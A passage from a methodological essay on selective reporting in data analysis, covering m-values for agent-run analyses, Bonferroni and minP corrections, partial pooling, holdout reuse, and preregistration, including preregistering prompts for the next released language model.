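The same low cost makes it practical to run many analyses and measure how unusual a published result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this. An analyst has agents run many reasonable analyses, finds the share with results at least as extreme as the published one in the same direction, and doubles it. If that share is 1.5%, the m-value is 0.03. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses for about $100. Of the results the human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if those results were typical draws from the agents' analyses.

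Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, but the teams may have worked differently from the agents. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, no agent's analysis exactly matched a human one. An unusual analysis may also be the best one. For example, one careful quiz can detect an effect that 19 cruder measures miss.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing alternative analyses changes what people believe. They asked 48 people with some statistical training two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Each question had nine reasonable analyses, with results that ranged from negative to positive. Participants stated their belief, looked at results they thought an AI agent had produced, and stated their belief again. They saw only the most extreme result in one direction for one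 question, and three or all nine results for the other.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 gives it a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered this weight by 0.28 on average, which would leave the same person at about 3. Participants also ended up closer to the middle of the nine results, though they took over two minutes longer and found the task harder. When asked what they would do next, only six of the 48 suggested a specific alternative analysis.

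The comparison favoured the longer display because the single result was always extreme, and a typical result would have misled people less. The middle result of nine analyses isn't necessarily correct. Still, the study suggests that readers shouldn't be expected to think of the missing analyses themselves. Showing three results worked about as well as showing nine, but the three were the lowest, the middle and the highest, so someone had to run all nine analyses to find them.

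### Tests with known answers

To test language models as scorers, a company could ask 2,000 users at the end of a session whether they got what they needed. It could then use 20 models, with 20 prompts each, to predict the answers from the transcripts. Comparing direct and hedged sessions under all 400 scorers would show how often a scorer finds a difference that the users didn't report. Repeating the test with the same prompts on later versions of each model would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the version.

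To test claims about a model's own values, researchers need models whose preferences they already know. One team could train copies of a model to favour particular outcomes, and a second team, without being told which outcomes, could try to identify them using several question formats, including one that lets the model express no preference. If the formats agreed on the trained preferences, and those preferences predicted what the models did when given tasks, forced choices would be much better evidence of values. A low rate of preference cycles in an ordinary model would mean little if the formats disagreed even about preferences the first team had trained.

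Researchers could settle the disagreement about agents by planting an effect of known size, or none, in datasets. They would give agents running the same model versions a neutral prompt, a stated belief or an instruction to find support. Half the agents in each group would have to run 100 analyses, while the rest would decide when to stop. The researchers would then compare the estimates and the conclusions separately with the true effect. If a stated belief distorted the estimates only in the long searches, limiting the search would help. If the estimates stayed accurate but the conclusions didn't, it would help more to have someone other than the agent use a fixed rule to draw conclusions from the estimates.

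## Do advance commitment, fresh data and correction repair the claims?

Suppose a reviewer asks the chat analyst how much of the seven-point gap in return rates is due to luck. The analyst could correct the p-value for having tried 20 rewards, test the return rate on sessions not used to choose it, or commit publicly to a reward before running anything else. Each option has drawbacks, and public commitment works much less well when the log already exists.

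### Correcting for 20 tries

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 rewards, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%. The gap in return rates has a p-value of about 0.022, so it is no longer significant. It would have been significant if 217 users had returned after hedged answers, instead of the 205 who did.

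The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. For a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the chance of detection falls from 35% to about 7%. An estimate must be at least 0.19 to pass, and those that pass average 0.22, more than double the true effect. The correction therefore makes a significant result more trustworthy, but at the expense of a less reliable published effect size.

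Bonferroni is also harsher than necessary when rewards overlap. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, recommend a method that takes the overlap into account. It shuffles labels, as the joint test for a specification curve does, but looks only at the smallest p-value:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the 20 rewards and note the smallest. Suppose it is the 0.022 for return rate.
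2. Shuffle the labels "direct" and "hedged" among the sessions, keeping each session's 20 scores together.
3. Recompute all 20 p-values and keep only the smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least a thousand times.
5. Report the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was 0.022 or less. This share is the adjusted p-value.

With the same correlation between every pair of rewards, the adjusted p-values come out roughly as follows.

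| Correlation between rewards | Bonferroni | minP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Mandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. The researchers had also looked at many other foods. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, a p-value that small appeared about 28% of the time.

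They also tested the method on records of 3,163 operations from their study of whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications. They found 48 reasonable ways to run the analysis. When they replaced the real complications with random ones, at least one of the 48 analyses gave a significant result in 70% of datasets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000. With minP, the rate stayed at about 5%. Bonferroni lowered it further but missed more real effects.

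Unlike a test based on the median result, minP can pick out one good measure among many poor ones, such as the careful quiz among 19 cruder rewards.

The shuffling is valid for the chat log because the company assigned the two kinds of answer at random. Hospital doctors choose treatments according to how ill people are, so shuffling the treatments would destroy that relationship along with any effect of the drug. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that simple shuffling isn't suitable in such cases. Even a valid correction accounts only for luck, so it would not have removed the false gains that Rhee found in the stroke registry.

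Correction also requires the analyst to know how many rewards to count. Someone who ran a single analysis, but would have run another on different data, has no list to correct for. With a complete list, correction can support the policy claim that hedging changes return rates. It can partly support a method claim by accounting for the 30 versions of a favoured reward that a team tried, but it can't show that the selected version will work on another log. It can't support the claim that users value hedging, because a low p-value doesn't show why they came back.

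### Pulling the estimates together

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, think this is the wrong way to approach the problem. Few effects in social science are exactly zero, so they worry less about false discoveries than about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. Their alternative, partial pooling, leaves the threshold alone and moves the estimates towards their common average:

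pooled estimate = m + (estimate − m) × T² / (T² + s²)

Here m is the average effect across the rewards, T is the standard deviation of the true effects, and s is the standard error of each estimate. The correction moves noisy estimates much more than precise ones, which hardly change.

The standardised difference in return rates was 0.145, with a standard error of 0.063. Suppose the 20 differences average 0.02 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05. The pooled estimate is then about 0.07, less than half the original, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.14. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.20 instead, the pooled estimate would be 0.13. The analyst has to estimate that standard deviation from the same 20 results or use outside knowledge.

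Gelman and colleagues tested partial pooling in simulations of eight schools that coached pupils for an exam, where the true differences between schools were small compared with the noise. The ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of its significant differences were in the right direction. With partial pooling, 5% of simulations produced a significant difference, and 89% of those differences were in the right direction. A Bonferroni correction could also have reduced the false alarms, but it would have left the estimates exaggerated.

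Pooling makes sense for the schools because every estimate measures the effect of coaching on the same exam. Gelman and colleagues say that pooling different outcomes often takes "a bigger methodological and conceptual jump". Return visits within five, seven and ten days are natural candidates for pooling. Pooling return visits with complaints is harder to justify, because a large effect on one is no reason to expect a similar effect on the other.

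The 20 rewards also all come from the same chat sessions, whereas each school had its own pupils. One chance split of users can therefore make many of the estimates too high together. Pooling would then pull the other estimates towards an average that is itself too high. A more elaborate model could allow for these shared errors.

Gelman and colleagues generally criticize correction, but they make an exception for a study of 2,000 Americans which reported that very attractive people have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 comparisons that the study could have made and concede that a threshold of 0.0025 might be reasonable there, since real differences in sex ratios are tiny. The same reasoning applies to the chat log if hedging probably has almost no effect on most of the 20 rewards.

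### Setting part of the log aside

An analyst can also split the log, choose a reward on one half and test only that reward on the other. A reward that fit the first half by chance has no advantage on the second, so the second half gives a valid p-value and an estimate that selection hasn't inflated. The analyst doesn't need to know how many rewards were considered.

With only 1,000 sessions, this protection sharply lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose hedging raises return visits by 0.15 standard deviations and does nothing to 19 other, independent rewards. Bonferroni on the full log will detect the effect about 26% of the time. With a split, return visits must rank first in the first half, which happens about a third of the time, and then reach significance in the second, which happens 39% of the time, so the combined chance is about 13%. Mandl and colleagues leave open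 which approach is more powerful in general. Collecting another 1,000 sessions after settling on return visits would work better than either, detecting the effect 66% of the time.

Nested selection lets the analyst test the choice of reward without setting aside half the log. The analyst divides the sessions into five parts, chooses a reward using four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every session therefore helps to test a choice made without it. The analyst may choose different rewards in different rounds, so the result describes how well this way of choosing works, not how good any one reward is.

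An easy mistake is to choose with all the data and then cross-validate only the final calculation. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, measured how misleading this can be for image classifiers, whose accuracy varies from one training run to the next. If some statistic from early in training predicts a run's final accuracy, researchers can subtract the predictable part and compare models more precisely. Choosing that statistic from hundreds of candidates is much like choosing a reward from a log, though the statistic only reduces noise and doesn't define success.

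Huang trained three kinds of model on three datasets, with 50 runs for each of the nine combinations, and searched five families of statistics in each combination. When Huang used all 50 runs to choose the best statistic, adjusting with it appeared to reduce noise in 44 of 45 cases. The adjustment increased noise in 39 of the 45 when Huang repeated the choice inside each round of cross-validation.

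Huang takes the 44 successes as a sign that useful statistics exist but are hard to identify from so few runs. That is probably true of some statistics, but luck could account for part of the apparent benefit. A search through 200 statistics unrelated to accuracy, over 50 runs, would typically find one that seemed to explain about 16% of the variation in accuracy. Nested selection worked for one kind of model, ConvNeXt-Tiny, when it searched all the families together, so selection can work when a few candidates are much better than the rest.

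Huang fixed a statistic beforehand, the model's validation error a third of the way through training, and it did better than most of these searches. With 50 runs per model, it narrowed the margin of error by 2% to 9% in eight of nine comparisons, but with ten runs it widened the margin in all nine. Fixing the choice removed the noise from searching but couldn't make up for a lack of data.

### Using a holdout more than once

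A holdout is data that researchers set aside during selection and use only to test the final choice. In practice, they often test a reward on it, dislike the result, change the reward and test again. After enough rounds, they have fitted the reward to the holdout too.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and labels that were coin flips. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a predictor. It scored over 63% on both sets, though no predictor's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the variables and test the predictor.

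Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a measure, and the program compares its average in the training data with its average in the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the holdout average with some noise added and takes one point off a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering. In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

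The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of misleading ones stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes this limit and proposes a different procedure for confirming hypotheses just before publication.

The chat company can't realistically get the formal guarantee. To estimate the averages of 20 rewards to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 million holdout sessions, even with a budget of one. An ordinary holdout needs only about 1,300 if the analyst fixes the list of 20 before opening it. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their simulation used looser ones. A company with a few hundred spare sessions would do better to list its rewards first and open the holdout once.

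A holdout taken from the same log covers the same month, chatbot and kinds of users as the rest of the data. It can reveal that a claim about a policy held only by chance, but a claim about a method also needs to be tested on data from elsewhere. For a claim about values, the holdout can only provide evidence that the behaviour wasn't a fluke.

### Committing before the data exist

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes a dated statement of the hypothesis, measure and analysis before seeing the data. The date matters because nobody can tune a measure to results that don't exist yet. But the chat analyst could compute all 20 rewards on Monday, register a study of return rates on Tuesday and repeat that analysis on Wednesday. The registration would describe the analysis accurately, but it wouldn't protect readers, because the analyst had already seen the results when choosing return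 rates.

Psychology offers some evidence that preregistration helps. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies, but only 36% of the repeats, gave significant results. The effects in the repeats were about half as large. This is good evidence that published findings were inflated and that new data can expose the inflation. The paper also cites comparisons in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This would be expected if preregistration works, but researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful or study different questions.

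Medicine has required registration of clinical trials for much longer, yet a 2018 review by Greenberg and colleagues, cited by Mandl and colleagues, judged that published trial protocols still did not specify their statistical analyses adequately. A registered reward can be underspecified too. If the chat company registers "user retention" as its measure, the analyst can still look at the results for both one-week and one-month retention before choosing which to use.

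Vaccaro lists 31 choices of this kind in experiments on AI agents, from the model version and the wording of the prompt to the handling of refusals. To show their effect, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, as people's do. Combining nine models with various prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from a drift away from the number to a drift towards it well above the human range. Some of that spread may be real, since the versions used different questions and numbers, and the effect need not be equally strong in all of them. But a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

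To register such an experiment with Vaccaro's template, a researcher therefore gives the exact model versions, the verbatim prompts and the number of prompts tried beforehand. A researcher who plans to test several models has to name them all and report every result.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it makes searching for a result so easy. That is a good argument that the field needs some safeguard, but it doesn't show that preregistration works, since a researcher can finish the search in private and then register the version that worked best. The template includes a question about earlier tries, but the answer depends on the researcher's honesty and memory.

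Another criticism is that any single registered analysis is arbitrary. Researchers can answer this by registering a multiverse of analyses in advance, along with a rule for combining the results. A harder problem to avoid is that a registered reward may turn out to be a bad one. If the chat company registered session length as its reward and then found that users in distress had the longest sessions, it should report the registered result and say plainly why nobody should act on it.

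### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way to preregister an analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher develops the prompt and analysis on current models, registers them with a list of eligible future models, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model to be released. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because it isn't available when the prompt is registered.

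They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two consecutive days in a food diary was lower in calories, which should be about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or picked the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether each false result recurred on the next model.

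| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results with a later model to check | 23 | 44 |
| Recurred on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all valid results that were false | 12% | 24% |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that their protocol would have stopped about 73% of the false results. The bottom row, counted from the entries in their results table, supports a more cautious reading. In the food diaries, a false result was barely more likely after an earlier false result than at any other time. The threshold was low enough that random guessing would reach it about 31% of the time. Most of these results were therefore probably due to luck, which a new model removes just as any fresh measurement would. If the threshold had been the 59% that a conventional significance test requires, only two of the 184 valid diary results would have counted as false.

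The peer reviews are a better test of whether a prompt that misleads one model also misleads the next. False results recurred about twice as often as their overall frequency would predict, and one prompt that presented ten reviews at once misled three models in a row. Waiting for the next model protects less against a fault that models share.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment in March 2026, and the first eligible release was Grok 4.20. One of the seven combinations that had misled the previous model also misled the new model. The protocol detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement with the old model did. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of ten days for the next release.

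This could help the chat analyst who uses a language model to score transcripts, because it would stop them from rewording the prompt until hedged answers scored higher. But the new model would score the same 1,000 sessions, with the same chance differences between the two groups of users, so the analyst needs new sessions as well as a new model.

### A protocol for the 1,000 sessions

The analyst has already seen all 20 results, so this log can no longer be used to confirm any claim about return rates. The analyst can still use it to design a study that tests such a claim.

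| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. State whether the claim is about a policy, a method or values, and what result would count against it | Suggested here |
| 2. Publish the results for all 20 rewards | Established practice |
| 3. Adjust the smallest p-value with minP | Established statistics; its use on a list of rewards is suggested here |
| 4. Choose one reward and use its pooled estimate to decide how many new users to include | Established methods, combined here |
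| 5. Register the reward's exact definition, the number of users and the test before the first new session | Established practice |
| 6. If a language model does the scoring, freeze the prompt and register for the next eligible model | Proposed by Thomas and colleagues, with tests on two tasks |
| 7. Register a second measure that could separate rival explanations of the first | Suggested here |
| 8. Assign new users to direct or hedged answers at random, run the registered tests and publish the results either way | Established practice |

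Step 4 greatly changes how many users the study needs. If the analyst takes the recorded difference of 0.145 at face value, the study needs about 750 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With the pooled estimate of 0.07, it needs about 3,200 per group. If 0.07 is closer to the truth, the smaller study would miss the effect nearly three times out of four, and someone might wrongly conclude that hedging makes no difference.

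Step 7 addresses the inference from return visits to values. With 3,200 users in each group and an effect of 0.07, about 110 more users would come back after hedged answers than after direct ones. The analyst could register a count of how many returning users repeat their question. If repeat questions account for most of the 110, the hedge probably left people without an answer, and the claim that they valued it would be much harder to defend. If hardly any users repeat their question, that explanation looks unlikely, but people might still have returned for other reasons, such as habit or wanting to test the chatbot because they found the hedge odd.

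If the analyst hasn't opened the log yet, a colleague can keep the outcomes hidden while the analyst chooses and registers a reward from the definitions alone. The 1,000 sessions can then serve as a proper test, provided readers trust the colleague.

### What none of this can fix

A registry can't show what an analyst looked at before registering, and no correction can supply outcomes for actions that aren't in the log. If a bias comes from how doctors choose treatments, next year's records will probably contain the same bias, and a registered analysis of them will confirm the biased result.

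Even a registered study with a million new users would not establish what people value, because it would leave open why they came back. To find out whether they wanted the hedge, the company would still have to collect a different kind of evidence and defend its assumptions about how people's behavior reflects what they want.
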